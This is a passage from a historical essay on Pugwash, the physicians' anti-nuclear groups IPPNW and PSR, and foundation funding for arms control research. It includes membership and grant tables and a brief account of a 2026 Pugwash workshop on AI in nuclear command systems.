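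Pugwash responded to the end of the Cold War partly by expanding its work on nuclear weapons. In 1991 it began a project on whether a world without them was desirable and feasible, and from 1992 it held workshops in Russia on the future of the Soviet weapons complex. But it also started workshops on the Middle East in December 1991 and on ethnic conflict in August 1992.

Pugwash and Rotblat won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the part nuclear arms played in international politics and eventually to eliminate them. Street notes that an organisation and an individual had never shared the prize before. Rotblat was 87 when he collected it, and Kreeger, in *Nobel Peace Prize Signals New Beginning For Pugwash*, acknowledged that the prize looked like a swan song. Rotblat and his colleagues insisted that their work was far from over and that the problems after the Cold War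 were in many ways harder.

John Holdren, who chaired Pugwash's Executive Committee, used the Nobel acceptance speech to defend the wider agenda. He said the founders had always understood that nuclear danger was linked to other weapons, conventional wars and the underlying causes of war. He was right about the Manifesto, whose signatories wanted to end war itself. Still, six of Pugwash's seven meetings in 1995 were about weapons of some kind, so the Nobel committee was rewarding work Pugwash still did.

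The prize strengthened Pugwash's reputation among experts, according to Christiansen and Simonen. This probably helped most in places where Pugwash had few established contacts. Its next leaders could introduce themselves in Tehran or Islamabad as heads of a Nobel-winning organisation that was not part of any government.

### Regional conflicts

George Rathjens, an American who was secretary-general from 1997 to 2002, brought Pugwash into the debate over military intervention. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and a discussion at a workshop in Spain convinced him that Pugwash should study when outsiders may use force inside a country. The resulting study group met four times between December 1999 and July 2001, the last time jointly with a Canadian-sponsored international commission on the same subject.

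Rathjens thought that Pugwash had an advantage on subjects like intervention and terrorism because its people came from so many countries. He did not claim that physicists knew more about these subjects than others did. His argument is the best answer to the charge that Pugwash lacked expertise in its new fields, at least where the problem was that enemies would not talk to each other, but it is a much weaker reason to hold a workshop on protein deficiency.

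Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, an Italian physicist, took over in 2002 and focused mainly on conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia. Pugwash brought Kashmiris from both sides of the dividing line together in Kathmandu in December 2004. It held workshops in Tehran in 2003 and 2006 and one in Iraqi Kurdistan in 2007, and it sent a delegation to North Korea. Cotta-Ramusino wanted to keep communication open and build respect between groups in conflict. His own priorities mattered a great deal, and Christiansen and Simonen describe the "sheer force of personality" he brought to the job.

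Governments in these regions had their own reasons to take part. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy recalled that the chairman of his country's Atomic Energy Commission asked him to go to Pugwash because the Indians were already there, and assured him that it was "pretty harmless". Much like the superpowers in the 1950s, Pakistan did not want its rival to take part without it.

Some long-standing members objected. Steven Miller, an American who first attended in 1988, told Christiansen and Simonen that many of the "old guard" felt European security and East-West arms control had fallen off the agenda. This is one man's recollection, but the list of meetings partly supports it. Pugwash held 28 workshops on nuclear forces from 1980 until July 1999, when the series stopped. Cotta-Ramusino did not end the series, since he took over three years later.

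Cotta-Ramusino's defenders replied that nuclear danger now lay in regional conflicts. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a war over Kashmir could become nuclear. Cotta-Ramusino himself argued that Pugwash had to understand why particular countries wanted such weapons or refused to give them up. Sandra Butcher, who worked for him, said that technical ideas like the sealed seismic stations of 1962 were no longer what was needed. The difficulty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was that people with completely different views of the world could not talk to one another.

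The reply is convincing for Kashmir, Iran and Korea. It is less convincing for Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories, where Pugwash also worked, and it doesn't cover the five workshops on HIV/AIDS or the three in Argentina that were mainly about inequality in Latin America. The Argentine and South African groups co-sponsored several of these workshops, and Pugwash probably held them to keep its national groups active.

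Cotta-Ramusino's approach also changed who took part. Pugwash had been a network of natural scientists working on technical questions, and it became one of diplomats, politicians, journalists and academics working on political ones. It could now offer little of its founders' scientific and technical competence on its main subjects, and by the 2000s many other organisations were also arranging unofficial talks.

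### New people, new money and a blurred purpose

The attendance list gives some idea of whether people who came for the new subjects stayed. Seven participants with surnames from Ab to Av attended "Feeding Africa", a 1978 symposium in Ghana, and six of them were Ghanaians who never went to another listed meeting. In the same range of surnames, 13 people attended a 1975 symposium in Cairo on peace and development in Africa, and seven of them went to at least one other listed meeting. These numbers are tiny, and local guests often come only once. The Ghana symposium did have some lasting effect, since Ghanaian scientists formed a national committee within a few months of it.

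The regional workshops brought in people who later had senior roles. Christiansen and Simonen interviewed Hussain Al-Shahristani of Iraq and Wael Al Assad for their history, among other key Council figures. Butcher and colleagues, who list Al Assad under Egypt, first record him at a 2003 workshop on the Middle East in Amman, and Al-Shahristani at another there in 2004. Pugwash would have had little reason to invite them if it had kept to arms control between Washington and Moscow.

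New subjects also attracted new donors. Canada's foreign ministry and its aid agency gave substantial support to the 2003 conference in Halifax, according to Pugwash. The theme was human security, meaning the safety of people rather than states, and an aid agency could justify paying for that more easily than for talks on missiles. But donors could influence the agenda. When Pugwash began workshops on terrorism using weapons of mass destruction in 2002, American foundations were giving more money for work on that subject. Pugwash's leaders had good reasons to study it a year after the September 11 attacks, so it's hard to say whether the funding or their own interest came first.

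Pugwash would probably have survived without the wider agenda. Even excluding the meetings in the table's two middle columns, it held about five a year from 2000 to 2007, roughly its yearly total in the late 1960s. Its experts on chemical and biological weapons alone met about twice a year. But a Pugwash limited to weapons would have been half the size, with fewer people from the Middle East and South Asia and fewer potential funders.

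The pace has held up since then. Christiansen and Simonen put the total at close to 500 meetings by 2025, which implies about ten a year after 2007. Much of the work depended on Cotta-Ramusino, though. He kept in touch with people constantly by telephone, text and email, and few of those messages are in the archive. His successor may not have inherited all of his contacts.

### Pugwash under Karen Hallberg

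Hallberg has kept the regional work but made weapons and European security central again. Pugwash held its 63rd conference in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025, ten months after she took office. It chose the date and place to mark 80 years since the atomic bombings, 70 since the Manifesto and 30 since the Nobel Prize.

Pugwash now divides its work into four programmes, on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security. Development and the environment no longer have their own programme. In June 2026 Pugwash held a workshop in Stockholm on what a nuclear war would do, and it later published the papers as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). A committee had considered the same question at the first meeting in 1957.

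The subjects that the old guard missed have also returned, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine divided Europe again. In 2026 Pugwash held a meeting in Armenia on European security after the war. The chair of an American arms control group attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. In October, experts from Russia and the Nordic countries joined an online discussion organised by Pugwash.

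Artificial intelligence is the newest addition to Pugwash's agenda. On 13 July 2026, Pugwash brought 20 specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry to Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The next day, it helped run a larger assembly of Nobel laureates on the same subject. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) summarises the specialists' views without presenting them as a consensus.

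The participants were most worried about early warning and command systems. They thought keeping a person "in the loop", as governments often promise, was not enough if an AI system decides what that person sees or leaves too little time to think. The person might approve a recommendation without really controlling the decision. AI could process warnings faster, but officials might need the time saved to check its output.

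They suggested stronger checks that orders are genuine, limits on unannounced software updates, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. They also wanted governments to agree early that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can verify this yet. They did not think Pugwash's experience with treaties would transfer directly, because AI has many uses and private companies build much of it. They therefore proposed regulating its military uses rather than all AI development.

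This is a more natural extension for Pugwash than development or the environment was, since half the subject is nuclear weapons. The participants thought AI companies often lacked nuclear expertise and governments did not understand commercial AI well enough, so someone has to bring the two together. At Addis Ababa, by contrast, Pugwash joined a discussion that development experts were already having. The participants in Rome all encouraged Pugwash to continue, but so far its work consists mainly of short meetings, and others are studying the same dangers.

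## What did the physicians' mass-membership model gain and lose?

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), founded by American and Soviet heart specialists in 1980, was a very different kind of network from Pugwash. Any doctor could join, the public was the main audience, and thousands of people came to the congresses. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Pugwash had two unsuccessful nominations in the 1960s, according to Kraft and Sachse, and did not win until 1995. But IPPNW lost most of its size after the Cold War.

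### The first attempt

In 1961 the cardiologist Bernard Lown and other Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). The next year the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave much of one issue to their articles on what a nuclear attack would do to Boston. They described the burns, blast injuries and radiation sickness at various distances from a one-megaton explosion and mapped the hospitals. The bomb would destroy most of the hospitals and kill the doctors and nurses inside. Lown and his colleagues argued that doctors had a duty to prevent nuclear war because medicine could do almost nothing for the survivors.

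Maddocks, an Australian doctor who later sat on IPPNW's executive committee, writes that even the Defense Department asked for reprints (Maddocks, 2014). After the Cuban missile crisis passed and governments signed the test ban, most people stopped worrying about an attack, and PSR "virtually disbanded". Pugwash, by contrast, began to meet more often.

A new group of Boston doctors, led by the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott, took over the defunct name Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in the late 1970s. Their advertisement about the medical dangers of nuclear power happened to appear the day after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in March 1979. *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that membership rose from 300 to 5,000 in two weeks, but credits the advertisement with only 500 new members. The smaller number is easier to believe because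 people joined by post. PSR passed 20,000 members within a few years.

Members could also remove their leaders, which nobody at Pugwash had the votes to do. They ousted Caldicott as president because they disliked her arbitrary style.

### Two cardiologists and a Russian speaker

Lown thought his own work at PSR had failed. In an interview with Spencer (1994), *Lown, Bernard*, he recalled that people answered every argument for disarmament with "you can't trust the Russians". He wanted Soviet and American doctors to counter that by working together in public.

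James Muller, a younger Harvard cardiologist, had the same idea in a hospital parking lot, according to Harvard Magazine's *Free Speech, the Bomb—and Donald Trump*. Muller had been the first American exchange student at a Moscow medical school. He was also the only American founder fluent in Russian, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Dr. Muller and the IPPNW*. But Lown had the more important contact in Evgeni Chazov, Brezhnev's personal doctor and a friend he had worked with for about twenty years.

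Chazov liked the plan but did not want to take part. He expected politics to swallow the movement and ruin both their careers. Lown argued with him for hours in March 1980 before he agreed. That December three Soviet doctors met three or four Americans in Geneva (accounts differ) and settled on four principles, which the Nobel Foundation printed in *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986):

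- IPPNW would deal only with nuclear war.
- Its members would act out of a doctor's duty to protect life and health.
- They would come from East and West, and spread the same facts everywhere.
- They could recommend steps to prevent war, but would take no position on the policies of any particular government.

In practice this rule excluded human rights, conventional weapons and nuclear power, and Soviet doctors could not have joined without it. But PSR, which had just revived by warning about reactors, now belonged to a federation that avoided the subject. The rule broke down in 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded a few weeks before IPPNW's congress in Cologne.

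### From 80 doctors to 200,000 supporters

National groups kept their own names and programmes within the federation. Each country sent one delegate to a council that elected the leaders, including one American and one Soviet co-president. The Soviet committee, with 60,000 doctors, therefore had as many votes as the branch in Fiji.

Members had something to do as soon as they joined. They gave talks they called "bomb runs", telling a hospital meeting or a church group what a nuclear weapon would do to their town. Any doctor could learn the talk, since it required no secret information and little knowledge of missiles. The atomic scientists of 1946 had frightened audiences in much the same way but then could not agree on a remedy. The doctors had one simple remedy, which they put on posters as a prescription: "Cease Nuclear Testing".

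The figures below come mainly from IPPNW's own material, including its milestones, *Our Mission* and a December 1987 brochure in the American Jewish Archives' *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1988). City University London's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW)* preserves IPPNW's 2010 description of itself.

| Year | Members claimed | Countries with a group | Congress |
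|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | | | 80 doctors from 12 countries (Airlie, Virginia) |
| 1984 | | | About 450 at the members' session (Helsinki) |
| 1985 | 145,000 | 40 | Budapest |
| 1987 | 170,000 | 55 | Over 2,500 from 60 countries (Moscow) |
| About 1990 | 200,000, including supporters who were not doctors | | 3,000 (Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1989) |
| Mid-1990s | | Up to 70 | |
| 2010 | "Thousands" | 62 | |
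| 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | 56 | Most recent was Nagasaki, 2025 |

Maddocks gives more than 200,000 members for 1985, but IPPNW was claiming only 170,000 two years later, so he probably moved the peak forward.

These totals overstate the number of active volunteers. More than a third of the doctors in 1987 belonged to the Soviet committee, and joining an official committee was not much like joining an American protest group. PSR had another 28,000, but not all of its members were active either. When it had over 30,000 doctors and students, three of its Dallas members told D Magazine that local doctors hardly took part. Still, even a small active share of 170,000 would far outnumber everyone who had attended a Pugwash conference by then.

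### An hour on Soviet television

Early one Saturday evening in June 1982, Soviet television broadcast an hour-long discussion of nuclear war by three American and three Soviet doctors. IPPNW estimates that 100 million people watched and describes the discussion as live. Lown remembered taping it two days earlier, after which Muller flew to New York with a copy that three American networks turned down.

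The doctors told viewers that the armed forces could not protect them and that civil defence would not work, and they discussed the cost of the military. Soviet broadcasting almost never covered such subjects, and Chazov's standing with Brezhnev probably helped get them on the air. Pugwash participants made some of the same points to Soviet colleagues in private, but no Pugwash meeting reached a comparable audience.

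Lown went further, claiming that the broadcast ended American alarm about Soviet civil defence because articles on the subject stopped appearing afterwards. He also credited the movement with Ronald Reagan's message to the 1983 congress, in which Reagan said a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The doctors had helped to shape American opinion, but a more obvious reason for Reagan to reassure people was the crowd of about a million that had gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

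### Did the doctors stop the tests?

From about 1983 Lown urged Soviet officials to stop testing nuclear weapons without waiting for the United States. He thought formal negotiations gave the public an illusion of progress, whereas a Soviet halt would lead Western voters to demand one from their own governments. The diplomat Alexander Bessmertnykh predicted instead that a halt would make headlines once, the Americans would ignore it, and the world would call the Soviets liars when they started testing again.

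Chazov resisted too, because foreigners would take anything he said as Soviet policy. He gave in minutes before a press conference in Los Angeles in January 1985. Lown recalled that an IPPNW official kept redrafting a joint statement until Chazov signed it, over the objections of the Communist Party man travelling with him. Officials in Moscow would have assumed that the leadership had approved the statement, but it had not. Gorbachev took power in March, and in early May people in Moscow told Lown that a halt to nuclear testing was coming. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

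In its list of milestones, IPPNW notes that the Soviet announcement came weeks after the doctors called for a moratorium. The timing proves little if the Soviet government had already decided by May. The January press conference is better evidence of influence, but the account comes from Lown, nine years later, and he could not say whether anyone in the Central Committee had known of the plan beforehand.

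The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) leave the doctors out of their account, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. They emphasise Velikhov, who became a close adviser to Gorbachev after the two visited Britain together in December 1984. They also point out that the idea of a halt was hardly new in Moscow, since Khrushchev had declared a similar one in 1958. They worked with Velikhov and naturally remember his part best. Lown said that he had urged Velikhov to set up a group to think about disarmament and had introduced him to von Hippel at an IPPNW congress.

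The doctors probably added to the pressure for a halt and may have done more to prolong it. Lown and Chazov met Gorbachev, and IPPNW believes they helped persuade him to extend the moratorium, which lasted through 1986. Gorbachev told the executive committee the next year that he took the movement's aims "into account in shaping our foreign policy". In 1993 he wrote to Lown that the INF Treaty would probably not have happened without Lown's help. IPPNW had solicited the letter as a tribute for Lown's retirement, so it should not carry too much weight.

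Lown later conceded that Bessmertnykh was right about the American response. Reagan did not join the halt. The House of Representatives voted for a matching halt in August 1986, but the Senate did not agree to stop American tests until 1992. Von Hippel and colleagues think Soviet openness impressed the House, after Moscow let American scientists put seismic instruments near its test site.

Lown said he panicked at the good news in May 1985 because he knew the Western peace movement was too weak to force Reagan to act. His plan needed a mass movement in the West and an ally in the Kremlin, but only the ally did what the plan required. This fits Evangelista's finding that outsiders could influence a closed state more easily than an open one.

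### The letter against Sakharov

Chazov's closeness to power also caused IPPNW's worst embarrassment. In August 1973 Soviet newspapers began a campaign against the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. A Chronicle of Current Events' *About Sakharov, Dec ’73* (2016) records a letter in which 40 members of the Academy of Sciences accused him of opposing détente. Also in 1973, Chazov and about twenty others signed a letter against Sakharov, apparently a separate one.

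Critics publicised the letter when IPPNW won the Nobel Prize. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, tried to stop the award, and so did his party's general secretary, who thought NATO deserved it more. Protesters travelled to Oslo. Time reported that journalists were haranguing Chazov about the letter at a press conference there when a Soviet television reporter collapsed. Lown and Chazov helped to resuscitate him. Lown then told the press that Soviet and American doctors cooperate in a crisis, a memorable reply that did not address the letter.

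Lown did so in his interview with Spencer. He said that Sakharov had supported American missiles, and that Harvard professors would also have denounced a colleague who asked Moscow to aim better missiles at Washington. He added that Chazov had offered to treat Sakharov whenever he needed care, and he blamed the CIA and German intelligence for digging up the letter.

The comparison with Harvard is weak. In 1973 Sakharov was warning that détente without openness would leave a disarmed world facing a powerful and secretive state. He did not suggest that the United States might need new missiles until 1983, ten years after Chazov signed. Sakharov was also later sent into internal exile, which a Harvard professor would not have faced. A more practical defence of Chazov is that a doctor who refused to sign such letters would probably not have been Brezhnev's doctor, and IPPNW would then have had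 far less access.

A similar quarrel arose before the Cologne congress, when the German organisers refused to let the Soviet psychiatrist Marat Vartanyan lead a workshop because émigrés linked him to the confinement of dissidents in mental hospitals. Lown insisted that Vartanyan was a geneticist who worked with rats, but conceded that Vartanyan had made excuses for Soviet psychiatry. Some of Pugwash's Soviet participants were compromised too, including a KGB man who once ran its secretariat at a conference. Pugwash suffered less because it met in private, whereas IPPNW depended on publicity and so had to defend its Soviet leaders to the press.

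### After the Cold War

IPPNW now has "tens of thousands" of supporters, at most half of its peak following. It still has national groups in 56 countries in 2026, almost exactly as many as in 1987, but some of them are now only a handful of doctors and students.

IPPNW's congresses became less frequent. It held the first nine in nine years, the next seven over fifteen and the following seven over nineteen. Lown said the early congresses took enormous effort, which fear of war had made possible. By 1994 he doubted that IPPNW could manage even one every three years.

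The income of IPPNW's central organisation has kept falling in recent years. It took in $595,720 in 2016, according to InfluenceWatch's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. In the year to June 2025 it raised $400,197 and spent $481,233, according to 990finder's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. The organisation's net assets would cover about sixteen months of spending.

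PSR is richer. It had revenue of $2.2 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, and a budget of about the same size in 2024. But it now works on climate change and toxic chemicals as well as nuclear weapons, and Impala's *Physicians for Social Responsibility* lists a climate foundation among PSR's recent donors, so its income is a poor guide to how much Americans will give doctors to oppose nuclear war.

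Other groups also merged or widened their aims. Britain's Medical Association for the Prevention of War, which dated from 1951 and rarely had more than 400 members, merged with a newer and more vigorous group in 1992 to form Medact, which took on poverty, population growth and the environment. IPPNW rewrote its mission that year to include preventing all wars. Maddocks reports that some members doubted whether any organisation could do so much, and that others asked what IPPNW was achieving while Médecins Sans Frontières was treating patients in war zones.

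### A campaign larger than its founder

IPPNW then started a campaign much bigger than itself. Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician, proposed an international effort to win a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2007 IPPNW and its Australian affiliate launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Doctors at the first IPPNW congress in 1981 had already called for a law against using nuclear weapons, like those against using chemical and biological ones.

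ICAN recruits organisations instead of individuals, and now has over 600 in more than 100 countries. It worked mainly with governments without nuclear weapons. At three international conferences, in Norway, Mexico and Austria, doctors and others presented evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people. The UN General Assembly then called a negotiating conference that no single state could block. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. By 2023 the treaty had 68 member states, according to *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, a joint editorial in medical journals.

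No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it has not removed any. It is still a clearer result than most of what Pugwash can claim, because the campaign sought a treaty and governments adopted one. IPPNW had learned to use its remaining strengths, which were medical authority and contacts in dozens of countries, where members could approach their own health and foreign ministries. Members did this again in May 2025, when the World Health Assembly voted 84 to 14 for a new study of the health effects of nuclear war.

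IPPNW has also attracted younger people. A record number of African medical students came to its 2023 congress in Mombasa, and two students spoke for it at a meeting of the treaty's members in 2025. Medical schools supply potential recruits every year, and medical students, unlike physics students, do not need to know anything about weapons. IPPNW's *Vital Signs* (2026) reports renewed contacts in Russia and China and new work on AI in nuclear command systems. The same issue includes tributes to McCoy and to Sidney Alexander, one of PSR's founders.

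### Compared with Pugwash

The doctors' network, IPPNW, costs more to run than Pugwash. In 1967 Pugwash's central office spent perhaps $100,000 to $150,000 a year in today's money. IPPNW's central office now spends more than three times that, even though the network is long past its peak. Nearly three-quarters of its funding comes from individuals, so no single foundation could force it to close by withdrawing support. But individuals tend to give when they are worried, and nuclear risk competes with many other worries for their donations.

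Despite their different structures, both networks reached the leadership in Moscow through a few trusted men. Lown thought Pugwash had been "out in the cold" until people close to Gorbachev joined its leadership, and that it then became much more influential. He was not a neutral judge of a rival, but Pugwash did acquire better-connected Soviet leaders in 1987. IPPNW's large membership may have given Gorbachev, who wanted support from the Western public, a reason to receive Lown, but it was not what gained IPPNW its access.

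The biggest difference between the physicians' groups and Pugwash was that the physicians' declined when people stopped worrying about nuclear war. PSR collapsed after 1963 and IPPNW shrank after 1991, while Pugwash kept meeting regularly both times. The physicians' groups could also grow much faster when fear returned. PSR went from 300 members to 28,000 in less than nine years, while Pugwash's conferences took in new people no faster than before.

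## What did foundation money build in the universities?

Pugwash and the physicians' groups relied mostly on people who already had another job. But from 1973, American foundations gave universities money to employ full-time arms control researchers, so that a young physicist or political scientist could make a career of it.

### The Ford grants

Paul Doty, who taught at Harvard, had attended the first Pugwash meeting and led the US-Soviet study group. He worried that the wartime generation of experts would retire without successors. McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, shared this worry. Bundy had been a dean at Harvard and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. According to local legend, the two came up with the idea of university centres over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, a Pugwash veteran who has long worked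 at Harvard's centre, thinks the story might be true.

In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security, about $33 million in today's money. Harvard received $3 million. Cornell received $400,000 over five years for a Peace Studies Program that the chemist Franklin Long had started in 1970. MIT, Stanford and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also got grants around the same time. Cornell's grant came to $80,000 a year, four times what Ford gave the American Pugwash group in 1970.

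Bundy bypassed the foundation's normal procedures, which made the programme quick and may also explain why his old university got two-thirds of the money. The grants came during the calm of détente, so they owed more to Bundy's priorities than to public alarm.

### From a grant to a career

Harvard paid for eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74 and had 21 research fellows the next year. Over the following 25 years it had more than 400, or about 16 a year. In 1976 the Harvard programme started a quarterly journal, *International Security*, where researchers could publish work on missiles and treaties that university hiring committees would take seriously. At Cornell, the MacArthur Foundation later paid for graduate fellowships and occasional postdoctoral visitors.

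Physicists were harder to place because physics departments hire people to do physics. In 2002 MacArthur offered universities money for faculty posts in which natural scientists would teach and study security policy as a major part of their regular work. The universities had to promise to keep paying for the posts afterwards. Many used the money for existing positions, but Cornell created a new one, shared between its peace programme and a department that studies science and technology.

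William Perry of Stanford and Ashton Carter of Harvard, who had trained as a physicist, both became US secretary of defense. Cornell produced nobody who rose as high and was better known for critics of the arms race. In the 1980s its physicists and colleagues at the University of Illinois organised a boycott of research on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it.

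Nobody seems to have published a study that follows the former fellows. The Harvard total shows that the centre could recruit young people steadily, which Pugwash never managed. It doesn't show how many stayed in arms control, or how many would have entered the field without a fellowship. The defence secretaries are weak evidence too, since Perry had held a senior Pentagon job before he worked on arms control at Stanford.

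Pugwash benefited from these posts without paying for them. Miller could take part in it for decades while Harvard employed him, much as a London hospital had once employed Rotblat.

### The surge of the 1980s

Most of the other donors started giving when Reagan's officials began talking about "limited" nuclear war. By 1984, at least 74 foundations were funding efforts to prevent war, and their grants had more than tripled in two years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves*. Almost three-quarters of the money went to think tanks and other experts. The Sloan Foundation was unusual in spending $500,000 a year to train 420 teachers for undergraduate courses. Eight in ten undergraduate peace studies programmes got no outside support.

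Carnegie Corporation of New York began its nuclear grants in 1983, and MacArthur set up a programme on peace and security the next year. The MacArthur programme's first director was Ruth Adams, a Pugwash veteran and former editor of the *Bulletin*. Over seven years she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients. The people who built the field in universities had often met through the older volunteer networks.

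Total spending is hard to track because each count uses its own definition. The figures for 1988 to 1996 come from a study by the sociologist Sada Aksartova, reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Is Foundation Grantmaking Biased*. Those for 2008 and 2009 come from Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010), a survey by an association of donors. The later figures come from Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, a forecasting question that uses figures from a database of grants.

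| Year | Foundation grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About $17 million or less | Preventing war |
| 1984 | $52 million | Preventing war |
| 1988 to 1996 | $193 million, or about $21 million a year | "Peace" |
| 2008 | $40.1 million | Controlling weapons, mainly nuclear |
| 2009 | $35.5 million | Controlling weapons, mainly nuclear |
| 2016 | $45.9 million | Nuclear issues |
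| 2017 | $72.9 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | Nuclear issues |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | Nuclear issues |

Figures for a single year can mislead because donors often announce several years' money at once. The most recent figures may be low because some foundations report late. Adjusted for inflation, the $52 million of 1984 would be about $160 million now.

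### After the Soviet Union

Foundations became richer in the 1990s but gave less to security. *Foundations in Security*, Pasic's review for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, cites a survey which found that grants for peace, security and international affairs had fallen while total foundation giving rose. Pasic also found it hard to say how much grants for new subjects had offset the decline, because donors were redefining security to include the environment and migration.

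Ford turned towards social justice at home, though it kept a security programme. MacArthur widened its interests. It paid for some of Cornell's work on ethnic conflict, then ended its general support for the peace programme there. MIT's arms control programme got six grants from MacArthur between 1992 and 2000, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Defense and Arms Control Studies Program*. The grants totalled $793,000, about $100,000 a year, and most were for particular projects such as a study of missile defences. Two were for little more than $20,000 each, which is not enough to hire a professor.

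The field recovered partly because the Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons and material spread across several poor and unstable countries, where someone might steal or sell them. In December 1991 Congress agreed to help pay for securing and dismantling them, a policy that foundation-funded researchers had helped develop. Arms control experts already understood much of the science, so they could move to the new subject without starting again. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made nuclear terrorism a major concern.

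In *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (American Diplomacy, 2010), a former MacArthur officer recalled helping to make $50 million in grants between 2002 and 2006. Carnegie and MacArthur later put more than $40 million over six years into research and meetings on securing nuclear material, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear gift basket*. Universities benefited from the recovery in funding, receiving 21% of all peace and security grants in 2008 and 2009, or about $54 million. Stanford alone received $4.3 million. Unofficial diplomacy of the kind Pugwash practised received 1.6% of the total.

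Ford closed its security programme in 2009. It had supplied 7% of peace and security grants over the previous two years, and the field absorbed the loss fairly easily because Hewlett and other donors were beginning to fund it.

### MacArthur leaves

MacArthur was much harder to replace. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, then another $100 million from 2015 to 2020 through what it called a "Big Bet". In 2021 it announced that it would stop making nuclear grants in 2023, after a final $30 million.

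The Big Bet's goal was to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur's board saw significant evidence of its grantees' impact in many areas, but no "line of sight" to that goal. Governments own nearly all the material, so 87 grantees sharing $104 million were always unlikely to eliminate it in ten years. MacArthur's choice of goal made it easy for even useful work to count as a failure. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, pointed to another possible reason. MacArthur's new president was reviewing all its programmes, and public interest in nuclear weapons had faded.

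According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), MacArthur had been giving about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors spent on nuclear issues each year. Toma, who had worked in the field's philanthropy for more than 15 years, feared a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She also calculated that the annual funding gap would be only about $5 million, because a newer donor, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give $10 million a year. Even with a gap that small, the field could lose many of its experts, because MacArthur's grants were large, flexible and lasted several years, and a new donor would not necessarily want to employ the same people.

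Toma was urging other donors to step in, so she had a reason to stress the danger. But grantees reported much the same after the money stopped. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* found that the nuclear field was having the most acute difficulties of those MacArthur was leaving, partly because it was already so small.

### Nuclear philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

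Carnegie, which renamed itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation in 2026, describes itself as the largest private funder of nuclear security. In April 2025 it set up a consortium with Longview and other donors, initially for two years and with $10.2 million, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance*. Carnegie circulates the proposals, and each donor decides which to support.

The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and it funded twelve for a total of $5.44 million, as listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). On the same day in January 2026, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants. Some of that was its share of the consortium's projects, so the two announcements total about $10.7 million, counting that share once. This is a modest sum for the field's largest donor and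 its partners, though it doesn't include all of the field's income for the year.

Carnegie Corporation of New York gave about $2.4 million to five universities, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). Princeton received $800,000, Harvard $600,000, MIT $400,000, and Dartmouth and Wisconsin $300,000 each. Several of the grants pay for work on AI or weapons in space, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* now gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear risk. The consortium held a second call in May 2026, with decisions due in the autumn or winter.

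Ford has shown no sign of returning to arms control. Its president announced seven new programmes in October 2026, and the closest to arms control is on "global cooperation" (Pollard, 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*). The Ploughshares Fund, founded in 1981, is still raising money for work on nuclear risk.

Government money has proved no safer. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Minerva, a Pentagon programme that funded social science research at universities, with up to $46.8 million in 2024. It also dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress had created in 1984. After a July 2025 workshop, Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, published an article warning that universities, think tanks and government offices all had fewer nuclear policy posts, leaving fewer openings for young specialists. This happened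 as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals approached its end in February 2026.

### Did the donors narrow the debate?

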